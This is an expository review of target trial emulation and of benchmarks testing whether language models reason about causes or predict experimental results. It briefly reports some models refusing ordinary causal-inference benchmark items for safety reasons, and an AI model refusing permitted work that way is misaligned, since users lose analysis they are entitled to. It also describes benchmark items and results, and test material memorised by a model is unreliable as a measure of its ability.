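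In the first two years of follow-up, the rate of heart disease was now 1.42 times as high among women who started hormones as among those who did not (95% interval 0.92 to 2.20). Over the whole follow-up, it was 0.96 times as high. The ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. The trial had enrolled mostly older women, and Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining difference from the trial. Confounding may have contributed too, and the researchers already knew the trial's result. But changing the study design made most of the apparent protection disappear, even though the nurses were the same and the recorded traits were much the same.

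This approach is now called target trial emulation. The analyst first describes the trial that would answer the question, including who is eligible, which treatments it compares, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. The analyst then uses the observational data to reproduce each element as closely as the records allow.

### Emulating drug trials with insurance claims

In the RCT-DUPLICATE programme, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues applied this approach to 32 drug trials, using American insurance claims (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). They usually compared patients starting one drug with patients starting another for the same condition. This removes much of the confounding, because both groups were ill enough for a doctor to prescribe something.

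The team later divided the trials into 16 that they could imitate closely and 16 that they could not:

| | All 32 trials | Close emulations | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with trial results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference no larger than chance would explain | 75% | 88% | 69% |

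They made this division after the main analysis, which may exaggerate the contrast. In *Design differences and variation in results between randomised trials and non-randomised emulations*, Heyard, Held and colleagues (2024) found that three differences explained most of the variation in agreement. In some trials, treatment began in hospital, where claims don't show which drugs patients receive. In some, patients had to stop earlier medication when they joined, which is unusual in ordinary care. And some drugs took a long time to work, but patients in ordinary care often stopped taking them early.

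Because of these three differences, the trial and the emulation addressed different questions. Even an emulation free of confounding could disagree with such a trial, because the drug may have a different effect when people take it for three months instead of three years. The claims data might even be the better guide for a doctor who wants to know what happens in ordinary care.

### Estimating the size of the bias

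A recent study of job training had a much more encouraging result than LaLonde's. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) linked the records of 105,216 participants in training programmes to anonymised tax data on 327 million American adults. They trained a model on people who did not take part, then used each participant's earlier work history, industry, demographics and neighbourhood to predict what that person would have earned without the programme. This prediction is the participant's "digital twin". The estimated effect is actual earnings minus predicted earnings, with a doubly robust correction.

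When checked against 37 randomised trials, the estimates had a typical error about as large as the trials' own and 60% smaller than that of older methods. LaLonde had about 16,000 CPS men to choose from, but these researchers had the whole population, so they could look for people in the same area with the same earnings path instead of extrapolating from people with quite different lives.

Chetty and colleagues don't claim to have eliminated hidden confounding. They accept that more motivated people may be more likely to enrol and to earn more, and use the trials to estimate how large the resulting bias tends to be. The gap between an observational estimate and a trial result has three sources, the bias and the sampling error of each study. If these are independent, their variances add up:

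variance of gaps = variance of bias + (observational standard error)² + (trial standard error)²

As an invented example, suppose the gaps between observational and trial estimates average zero and have a standard deviation of $1,300, with standard errors of $300 for the observational estimates and $1,000 for the trials. The bias then has a standard deviation of about $775. For a new programme with an observational estimate of $3,000, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval from about $2,400 to $3,600. Allowing for bias as well widens the interval to between about $1,400 and $4,600, but the analyst can still conclude that the programme probably works.

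This is a practical answer to the objection that nobody can test for hidden confounding, because it replaces the assumption of no bias with a record of how far past estimates differed from experiments. Such a record is useful in this field because fewer than 1% of about 5,000 American programmes have had a randomised evaluation. The method still assumes that the bias in an untested programme resembles the bias in the tested ones. That could fail if programmes that agree to a trial recruit people differently from those that don't. A record built on job training also can't be used to estimate the bias in studies of drugs or advertising.

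In *Using Big Data to Understand What Works*, the Social Finance Institute, a partner in the project, describes the estimates as being as reliable as those from randomised trials. That may be true of trials of the usual size, but a trial's error shrinks as more people take part, while the bias in an observational estimate remains however many tax records the model uses. The developers also have a stake in the method. The paper discloses that Chetty leads an organisation that uses it to choose training programmes to invest in.

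A small experiment can also correct the bias in a large dataset. School districts have records of class sizes, test scores and graduation, but they don't assign pupils to classes at random. Experiments on class size often record test scores but not graduation, which happens years later. *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Chetty, Athey and Imbens, 2025) combines the two kinds of data.

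Suppose, again with invented numbers, that small classes raise test scores by 5 points in the experiment, but pupils in small classes score 3 points lower in the district's records. Those pupils must have been about 8 points weaker for some unrecorded reason. Suppose also that, among pupils in classes of the same size, each point lower in test score goes with a graduation rate 0.2 percentage points lower. The 8-point weakness would then lower the graduation rate of pupils in small classes by 1.6 percentage points. If their recorded rate is only 0.6 percentage points lower, small classes must raise the graduation rate by 1 percentage point.

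In the real data, regressions on district records estimated an effect of class size with the opposite sign to the one found in Tennessee's STAR experiment, and controlling for recorded traits didn't change that. The corrected estimates matched the experiment. They imply that cutting third-grade classes by 25% raises high-school graduation by 0.7 percentage points. The method assumes that the same hidden factors affect both test scores and graduation. If parents who push for small classes also help their children finish school in ways that don't affect test scores, the correction won't account for this. The method also assumes that the experimental effect carries over to the district, a problem that selection diagrams address.

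### When to believe an estimate without an experiment

Imbens and Xu contrast the job-training data with a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which researchers used to study how winnings affect earnings. Prizes are nearly random, although winners of different amounts also differed in other ways, probably because some had bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. The data included earnings for six years before the win and easily passed the placebo tests. The analysts knew roughly how people came to win prizes and could adjust for past earnings, which reflect motivation, health and much else that no survey records. Facebook's analysts had thousands of features but had to correct for a selection process designed to find likely buyers.

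Agreement between methods is limited evidence that their estimates are correct. In Windows, all five methods agreed fairly well on the targeted outcome, and all five were wrong. They all assumed that the recorded traits included every important confounder, so their agreement was no evidence for that assumption. In *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers who work with health records to compare several modelling approaches, since stable results build confidence, but they also recommend testing for an effect where experts know there is none, which can reveal that an important confounder is missing.

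They conclude that researchers should treat causal estimates from health records as hypotheses for trials to test. This is a sensible default for a single study, especially one that compares treated patients with untreated ones. It seems too strict for a close emulation that compares two similar drugs, given how well such emulations have matched trial results.

But the published record may overstate how well observational estimates match experiments. Researchers who know the experimental result can keep revising an analysis until it matches, even without meaning to, and a paper about a new method is more attractive if the method works. The method's developers can also choose a favourable benchmark, as the popularity of the CPS data shows. The RCT-DUPLICATE team selected trials that looked feasible to emulate. Imprecise estimates also pass tests of agreement more easily. With the PSID data,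 for example, negative estimates did not differ significantly from a positive experimental result. Other comparisons understate the agreement, because LaLonde's survey groups were unusually unsuitable and advertising is an unusually hard case, with very small effects.

Hindsight cannot influence a prediction made before a trial's results are known. In *Using Real-World Data to Predict Findings of an Ongoing Phase IV Cardiovascular Outcome Trial*, Patorno, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2019) predicted the result of a trial comparing two diabetes drugs, linagliptin and glimepiride. From insurance claims, they estimated that the rate of serious cardiovascular events would be 0.91 times as high with linagliptin as with glimepiride, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.05. The trial later found a ratio of 0.98.

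## Do language models reason about causes or recall them?

Analysts now often give a language model their data and ask it what effect a treatment had. A correct answer is weak evidence that the model worked anything out, since the answer may have been in its training text. On the "causal parrots" view, language models get causal questions right only by repeating what was in that text. Researchers test this with questions that a model can't answer from memory. They invent causal structures that nobody has written about, or replace familiar names such as "smoking" with meaningless ones. They also ask about effects that the data don't determine, where the right response is to decline to answer (abstention).

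### The first benchmarks

Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two early benchmarks in 2023. In one of them, Corr2Cause, each question lists which of several lettered variables are correlated, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and there are no other variables. Then A and B must both be causes of C, because any other causal arrangement would normally make A and B correlated too. The 17 language models tested did little better than guessing. Models trained on such questions did much better, but their scores fell when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the letters.

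CLadder has roughly 10,000 yes/no questions. Each describes a small causal system, gives the relevant probabilities and asks about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual. GPT-4 got 62% right. Later models have not done much better when they have to answer in one word. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested nine large models released between 2024 and 2026 on CLadder's intervention questions, and the models scored between 60% and 71%.

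### Replacing the names

In their main experiment, Yu and Zhou replaced the variables' names with symbols, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, and kept the probabilities the same. A model that calculates its answer from the probabilities should do equally well on both versions. The experiment also covered CRASS and e-CARE, two multiple-choice tests of everyday causal reasoning.

| Test and models | Original names | Symbols |
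|---|---|---|
| CLadder interventions, five small models | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| CLadder interventions, nine large models | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS, nine large models | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE, nine large models | 81.1% | 63.0% |

The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE show little about reasoning, because those tests supply no probabilities and Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. A question about what would have happened if a vase had fallen on concrete becomes a question about an X₁ falling on an X₂, which nobody can answer.

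CLadder is a fairer test because its questions include the numbers needed to answer them. Yu and Zhou also checked whether symbols simply make questions harder to read. Symbols did not change the five small models' accuracy on questions about associations, or on a set of intervention questions whose variables already had made-up names. These checks are limited because the models scored about 51% on the association questions with the original names and were also near chance on the questions with made-up names, so their accuracy could hardly fall. A comparison between topics is more convincing. With symbols, accuracy on intervention questions dropped by 21 points in stories about vaccines and 12 in stories about smoking, where most people have firm expectations, but rose by 9 points in stories about water.

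Some of the altered questions are also faulty. One original question gives the probability that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee and for people who don't, then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The altered version still gives the figures for people who "drink coffee" but asks about "X₂ coffee". Another altered question labels the outcome X₃ in the premises and X₂ at the end. Yu and Zhou picked these examples because one model's confidence fell sharply on them, so they may not be typical.

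The small models' near-chance accuracy on questions with made-up names is probably the best evidence that they relied on familiar names. Those questions are well formed, and the same models got 62% of the intervention questions right when the names were familiar.

This evidence comes from models that had to answer immediately, without working through the arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost only 3 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. With five worked examples, the small model Qwen2.5-14B got 72% of the altered questions right, compared with 64% of the originals without examples. Yu and Zhou did not test models with tools, but the gap would probably shrink further if a model could turn each question into a short program, because the names don't affect the calculation.

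### People and models on the same questions

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) also replaced names, but they let models reason first in some versions of the test. They asked more than 20 models to make the same 11 kinds of judgment that 48 students had made in an earlier experiment. Each judgment concerned two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the weather, society or the economy.

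Suppose an effect has only two possible causes, each independently present half the time, and either one always produces it. Someone who sees the effect should think the first cause is present with probability 2/3. If they then learn that the second cause is present, they should lower this to 1/2, because the second cause already explains the effect. If they instead learn that it is absent, they should raise the probability to 1.

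Psychologists call this "explaining away", and people do too little of it. The students' estimates differed by only about 10 points between the two cases, while most models' estimates differed by much more. The students also tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other before they knew anything about the effect, even though the stories described the causes as independent. Most models avoided this mistake. The stories didn't specify how strong the causes were, so only the pattern of answers can be judged, not the exact numbers.

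Dettki and colleagues then fitted a small causal model to each set of answers. Most language models treated the stated causes as close to sufficient and gave little probability to the effect arising from anything else, while the students gave this more probability. Considering only the stated causes helps with textbook exercises, but in a hospital the danger often comes from a cause that nobody mentioned, such as frailty. However, the prompts did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, so the students and the models may have interpreted the task differently.

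Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned almost the same way when random strings of ten characters replaced the names, even with irrelevant sentences added. Many other models were less stable, but step-by-step reasoning usually helped. This is evidence against the idea that models need familiar names to reason about causes. However, all 11 judgments use the same simple causal graph, which the prompt spelled out, and no students took the version with random names.

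### An exam built from hidden causal models

A real analyst has to read a description of the situation, decide whether the data can answer the question, and then either calculate an answer or decline. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, built a benchmark that tests all of this together. They produce each test case, or "scene", as follows:

1. A program draws a causal graph from a catalogue of standard patterns, such as a confounder or an instrument, and sometimes attaches one or two smaller patterns.
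2. A language model names the variables and writes a realistic story about them. Further checks compare the names and the story with the graph, and send back any version that leaves out an arrow or reverses one.
3. The program draws an equation for each variable and generates a table of data. Because it knows the equations, it can also calculate the true effect of any intervention.
4. In many scenes, it replaces some variables with noisy measurements and gives their true values for only a small share of the rows.
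5. Algorithms based on the do-calculus determine which effects are identifiable.

The model under test receives the story, the data and a question, and can write and run code but has no internet access. The question may ask it to draw the graph, decide whether an effect is identifiable, or give an average treatment effect, a 95% interval or a counterfactual quantity. If the quantity is not identifiable, the only correct response is to abstain, and abstaining when there is an answer is marked wrong.

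For estimates, the score depends on the size of the error. For 95% effect intervals, the penalty is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true effect, scaled to the size of the effect. If the true effect is 0.6, then before scaling, an interval from 0.3 to 0.5 has a penalty of 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 4.2, while one from 0.1 to 0.7 has a penalty of 0.6. A model therefore scores best when its intervals accurately reflect its uncertainty.

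Leban and colleagues tested twelve models, three times each, on two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix partly based on published studies and existing benchmarks. The hard exam has 200, most with very noisy measurements. On items with right-or-wrong answers, including those that called for abstention, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% on the realistic exam and 90.4% on the hard one. In the table, "Answered" covers those of these items that were answerable and that the model tried to answer. "Abstention" covers the rest, where the model should have abstained or did.

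| Model | Realistic: answered | Realistic: abstention | Hard: answered | Hard: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% | 78% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 52% | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 48% | 85% | 83% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% | 79% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 59% | 88% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 96% | 34% | 86% | 49% |

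On the realistic exam, most models got nearly all the answerable questions right, but they often gave answers to unanswerable ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower on the answerable questions, partly because it refused some for safety reasons. On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra was almost perfect at deciding when to abstain, but several models scored higher on the questions they answered.

All twelve models could read the causal structure from the story. They drew the graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts on the realistic exam, and three of the six failures were safety refusals. The story made this easier by describing every arrow and pointing out which variables nobody measured. With real hospital records, the models would have to discover for themselves that doctors withhold a drug from frail patients. Identifiability is harder to judge because the story doesn't include the answer, so a model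 has to work it out from the graph.

### The irrigation example

In one scenario, farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. They irrigate only if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Irrigation disturbs the topsoil and increases erosion, while permeable subsoil reduces erosion. The data include the subsidy, whether each farmer irrigated, and the erosion, but nobody measured the subsoil.

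Models had to name the variables that an analyst must not adjust for when estimating irrigation's average effect on erosion. They could also answer that the effect was identifiable but not by adjustment, or that it was not identifiable at all.

The last answer is correct, as a simplified version with invented numbers shows. Suppose a quarter of the fields are in each row:

| Subsoil (unrecorded) | Subsidy | Irrigated | Erosion, tons per hectare |
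|---|---|---|---|
| Permeable | Low | No | 2 |
| Permeable | High | Yes | 5 |
| Impermeable | Low | No | 6 |
| Impermeable | High | No | 6 |

Irrigated fields lose 5 tons on average and the others lose 4.67, so irrigation seems to do almost nothing. Using the subsidy as an instrument seems to avoid the bias from the hidden confounder. Fields with a high subsidy lose 5.5 tons on average and those with a low subsidy lose 4. The high subsidy raises the share of irrigated fields from zero to half, so the instrumental estimate is 1.5/0.5 = 3 tons of extra loss.

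That is the correct effect for permeable fields, where irrigation raises erosion from 2 tons to 5. But no farmer ever irrigates an impermeable field, so the records would be the same whatever irrigation did there. If it would raise erosion from 6 tons to 7, the average effect over all fields is 2 tons. If it would raise erosion from 6 tons to 16, the average effect is 6.5 tons.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right answer in all three runs. Seven models answered every time that the effect was identifiable but not by adjustment. Their reasoning shows several routes to the mistake:

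- Kimi K2.6 worked out that an instrument gives the effect only for fields whose irrigation depends on the subsidy. It then guessed that the question came from a course that expected the simpler answer, and that "the problem might not be that nuanced".
- Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear and additive, which would have made the average effect identifiable, but the story doesn't support that assumption.
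- Qwen 3.6 35B confirmed that the subsidy met the usual conditions for an instrument and stopped there, without asking whose effect the instrument would reveal.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also first treated the subsidy as a solution, but then found that the story's threshold for irrigating ruled out a simple linear model.

This was the most common reasoning error on the exams. Models wrongly treated an effect as identifiable 796 times, and 502 of those errors came from scenes built around an instrument. On the hard exam's other standard pattern with a non-identifiable effect, ten of the twelve models were right more than 92% of the time. The models seem to have recalled that instruments solve hidden confounding, but not that the solution usually covers only part of the population. They weren't recalling a fact about irrigation, since the scene was new.

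The grading is a little harsh on Claude Opus 4.8, because the exam gives no credit for an answer that is right under a further assumption. Many human analysts assume that an effect is the same for everyone, and an answer that states this assumption could be useful.

### When models abstain

Leban and colleagues found that how a question is phrased affects whether some models abstain. On the hard exam, Claude Opus 4.8 made the right decision about abstaining 87.5% of the time when the question was about identifiability, but only 45% when it asked for an estimate of the effect. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 79% and 36%. GPT-6 Astra was right every time on both types of question. With Claude and Gemini, it may therefore help to ask whether the data can answer the question before asking for an estimate.

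Models may have had little practice at declining to answer causal questions. Leban and colleagues looked for real causal problems to base their exam on, and 99.6% of those they found had identifiable effects, because people rarely publish problems they can't solve. If training data are similarly one-sided, models will learn that causal questions nearly always have answers. Kimi K2.6's guess about what the examiner wanted fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation.

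Models also abstained when they should have answered, mostly in scenes where the front-door method makes an effect identifiable despite a hidden confounder. Some detected the confounder and declined to answer. The average pass rate on the hard exam's front-door scenes was 41%, with individual models ranging from 87% (GPT-6 Astra) to 4% (Gemma 4 26B). Refusing whenever a story mentions something unmeasured is therefore also a poor way to judge identifiability.

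### Why the intervals are too narrow

Only 39% of the models' 95% intervals for effects contained the true value. The share was 79% when the variables were measured cleanly and 29% with the noisiest measurements. GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained the true value 46% of the time. It came first on the realistic exam but fourth overall on the hard one, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because of its weak intervals.

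Leban and colleagues looked at the code behind these answers. The models usually chose a suitable formula, and nearly all computed intervals with standard methods. Those methods mainly measure how much an estimate would vary between samples. They don't correct for bias, which can arise when a model has to reconstruct a variable from noisy measurements.

According to the paper, 72% of the intervals that missed were centred about right but too narrow, and would typically have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value. Calling these intervals "centred about right" is generous when effects are small. They include one from a scene in which the true effect was −0.121 and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate was about a seventh of the true effect, and a reader would have concluded that the treatment might do nothing. All eight leading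 models missed the true value on this task in every run.

Repeating an analysis can reveal uncertainty that a single interval doesn't show. In another scene, almost every unit with a low value of the confounder received the treatment and almost none with a high value did, so any estimate depended heavily on extrapolation. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the effect as 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs, while the true effect was 0.42. But repetition doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time, as seven models did with irrigation.

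The exam also gives some evidence on whether models rely on familiar names. Leban and colleagues changed the stories and variable names in some scenes without changing the structure, and the results were stable. They replaced realistic names with other realistic names, so this wasn't the same test as Yu and Zhou's. Still, it suggests that models with tools and time to reason don't depend on a particular story to get the answer.

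An agent that could run experiments would not need to abstain in the irrigation scene, because it could irrigate some impermeable fields and measure the erosion. Two other benchmarks from 2026, which Leban and colleagues compare with their own, test this kind of work. In CausalGame, agents collect data in 14 fixed game stories that contain hidden confounders, noisy measurements and biased samples. They then write an explanation, and the score depends on which of its causal claims the evidence supports. In CausaLab, agents can make only a limited number of interventions in a simulated laboratory whose hidden causal model changes every time.

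### Knowing the statistics and knowing the effect

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) asked a more basic question, whether language models can accurately estimate how common things are. They wrote 169 tasks based on ten sources of American data about health, income, education, drug use, crime and other subjects. In one task, the model must estimate the probability that a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. Other tasks specify up to five traits.

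A model scores 100 if its answers are as close to the data as sampling error allows, and 0 if they are no better than an uninformed guess. If 40% of a group have done something, an uninformed guess of 50% is 10 points off, so a model that answers 45% halves the error and scores about 50. When asked directly for a probability, the best openly available models averaged 41 on tasks with one trait and 33 on tasks with more than one.

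On a subset of the harder tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models, but not well. A rule that gave every group the national average would have scored 46, and Plečko and colleagues note that if scores were rescaled to put this rule at zero, every model would score close to zero. However, the rule uses the true average, which the models weren't given. GPT-4.1 had scored zero on 11 tasks, and it scored zero on all of them again with web search. These models are now well over a year old.

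Plečko and colleagues conclude that the models' causal knowledge must be limited too. They rely on the causal hierarchy theorem and its companion result, which shows that a causal graph without the observational distribution doesn't determine the effects of interventions either. If a model has that distribution wrong, they argue, nobody can guarantee that its answers about interventions are right.

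The result holds for effects that someone derives from a graph and observational statistics, but a model can also learn an effect without deriving it. For example, it could learn the average treatment effect at the 1,000-patient hospital from a trial report, without learning how many patients are severe cases, how often doctors prescribe the drug, or how many treated and untreated patients die in ordinary practice. An answer can also be correct without a guarantee. And a model that receives the data with the question, as in CausalDS, can calculate the statistics instead of recalling them.

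Poor statistics do matter when a model has to combine an effect with facts about a population. In the earlier example of two cities, a model that knew the treatment's effects on young and old people, but thought New Yorkers were as young as Angelenos, would underestimate the average gain. A user can avoid this by supplying the age distribution.

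## Can models predict the results of experiments they have not seen?

A randomised experiment measures P(Y | do(X = x)) directly, apart from chance error. Researchers can therefore test a model's causal knowledge by describing an experiment to it, asking it to predict the result and comparing the prediction with what happened. Unlike a simulated benchmark, this test doesn't require a known causal graph, and researchers don't need to know how the model reached its answer. The experiments must be randomised, because a model that predicts the results of observational studies well may have learned what such studies usually report, including their confounding.

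The test also fails if the result was in the training text or in the description that researchers gave the model. Recalling the result of one trial is no evidence of how well the model would predict the effects of a new drug or policy.

### How results leak

Both kinds of leakage appear in an audit by Fezzi (2026), *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*. Fezzi asked four language models how likely each of 675 past cancer trials was to have run to completion. These forecasts are about the trials, not the drugs, but the same kinds of leakage are also a risk for forecasts of treatment effects.

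The enrolment figure in a trial registry can reveal whether a trial stopped early, although it looks like part of the design. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, and trials that stop early usually fall well short of their plan. Fezzi scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random completed trial above a random stopped one, so guessing scores 0.5. Planned enrolment scored 0.455. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment scored 0.755, higher than a conventional machine learning model that used all the fields (0.716).

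The language models could also recognise the trials. When given only the design, without the title, identifier or enrolment, they returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them. With enrolment withheld, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.899 on these trials and GPT-5.5 scored 0.844. On 136 trials whose outcome reached the registry after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell to 0.722 and GPT-5.5's fell to 0.647.

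Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because Fezzi selected the newer trials by different rules. Claude's training data also ended about six months later than GPT-5.5's, so it could have included some of the newer outcomes. But Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 was only 0.01 on trials that ended between the two cutoffs, and 0.24 on trials that ended after both. If memorized outcomes had produced the lead, it should have been larger on the trials between the cutoffs. However, the group that ended after both cutoffs has only 43 trials, nine of which stopped early.

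### Survey experiments

In 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published a test in *Nature* of whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 a profile of a hypothetical American, the material one group had received, and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for many profiles and took the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted effect.

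The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies not published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so remembered results can't explain it. In 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

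GPT-4 matched experts at predicting the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

In the *Nature* study, however, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. Correlation doesn't measure this error. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, and the model correctly identifies the best message. But its errors are 2, 4 and 6 points, the same as if it had predicted no effect for all three messages. Someone deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost would first have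 to halve the predictions, and would know to do so only from earlier comparisons with experiments.

Bickley also notes that combined GPT-4 and human forecasts were more accurate than either alone, and that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Effects that depend on circumstances seem harder to predict than overall effects. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments, the model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

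Some tests protect less against leakage. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate people making foreign-policy decisions together, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. But the human experiments date from 2022, before GPT-4o existed. They also tested well-known biases, such as greater risk-taking when a choice is described in terms of losses, so a model could predict the direction of the effects from what psychology textbooks say about them.

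### Economics trials after the cutoff

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models for the size of an effect directly, without simulating any participants. The procedure was as follows:

1. Vivalt found studies, nearly all of them randomised, whose plans were in a public registry and whose results first became public in 2026.
2. One language model wrote forecasting questions from each plan, and another reviewed them. Neither received the results. One question asked how much a change in an online shop's pricing would alter the share of visitors who buy something.
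3. The forecasting models received the plan and the questions, with no access to the internet. They gave an average forecast and a range for each question.
4. Vivalt matched the questions to the reported results and expressed both in standard deviations of the outcome.

For a yes/no outcome that occurs in 40% of people, one standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 4.9 percentage points.

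Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations, or 2.6 percentage points in the example. A rule that always predicted the average effect in the other papers had a median error of 0.082, or 4.0 points. The table shows mean squared errors on the same papers:

| Forecast | All questions | Sampling error removed |
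|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average of other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

The right-hand column corrects for chance error in the trials. If a trial's standard error is 0.08, even someone who knew the true effect would have an expected squared error of 0.08² = 0.0064 when scored against the trial's result. Vivalt therefore subtracted the squared standard error wherever it was available. With this correction, Astra's error was 55% lower than that of the average of other papers. It was 39% lower without the correction, and 36% lower when every question, rather than every paper, counted equally.

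Decision-makers often have better evidence, such as earlier trials of the same treatment, than an average over unrelated papers. Vivalt used an older collection of development trials to measure how well such evidence predicts the next result. After rescaling to match the size of the recent effects, the mean squared error of these predictions was 0.0352. Astra's error was lower, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the two sets of trials covered different treatments.

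Astra's forecasts also exaggerated the differences between effects much less than GPT-4's had. When two of Astra's forecasts differed by 0.10 standard deviations, the reported effects differed by about 0.086 on average.

The models judged their own uncertainty well. They gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results, and for five of the six models the ranges contained between 75% and 83%. The ranges from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, contained 65%. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so the width gives a user some idea of which forecasts to distrust. These ranges were much more reliable than the intervals in the CausalDS exam, perhaps because Vivalt asked the models to allow for uncertainty about the effect as well as sampling error.

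### How good were the safeguards?

Vivalt excluded a paper if anyone had disclosed any of its findings before a model's test period began. Searches found disclosures in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and an author's remarks to the press. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the sample but some for the excluded papers, which suggests that the question can detect leakage. Finally, Vivalt removed up to half the papers, starting with those that each model had forecast best. The models kept their advantage over the average of other papers, which they should have lost if leaked results had produced their low average error.

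Information could also have leaked through the plans, some of which reported findings from pilots (small trial runs). Three of Astra's 21 papers had pilot findings, but they supplied 611 of the 862 questions. Without those three papers, Astra's mean squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the remaining papers, so the pilots don't explain its success.

The way the questions were selected is a bigger limitation. The registered plans yielded 14,103 questions, but Vivalt could match only 5,307 to reported results and kept 1,459 for the main analysis. These came from studies with detailed plans, and models tended to forecast studies with longer plans more accurately. The results therefore apply to treatments that researchers considered worth testing and described carefully. Forecasts would probably be worse for a mayor's half-formed idea for a new programme. Vivalt also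 had no human forecasts of the same results, so the study doesn't show whether the models beat experts.

### Simulated participants in two vaccination trials

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, which simulated the participants of two trials aimed at raising COVID-19 vaccination. The trial in Sweden randomly assigned individuals to a payment of 200 kronor, one of three kinds of nudge, a condition without reminders or a control group. The trial in Ghana assigned whole villages to a health message, a small or larger cash incentive, or a placebo video. Official records showed who got vaccinated.

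The models were GPT-4o and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each participant, a model received a profile and the assigned treatment and gave a probability of vaccination. Batistoni and colleagues used the open models as released and after three kinds of further training, or fine-tuning. One used a collection of other vaccination trials and surveys, another used a pilot made up of 20% of the trial's own sample, and the last used the collection and then the pilot. They compared the predicted effects with those in a held-out 60% of the sample. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points, with the range across the four open models:

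| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Open models as released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other vaccination studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that chance alone could produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

Without the pilot, the models' predictions were often far off. After fine-tuning on other vaccination studies, the four models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the Swedish payment, compared with an effect of 4.7 points in the held-out sample.

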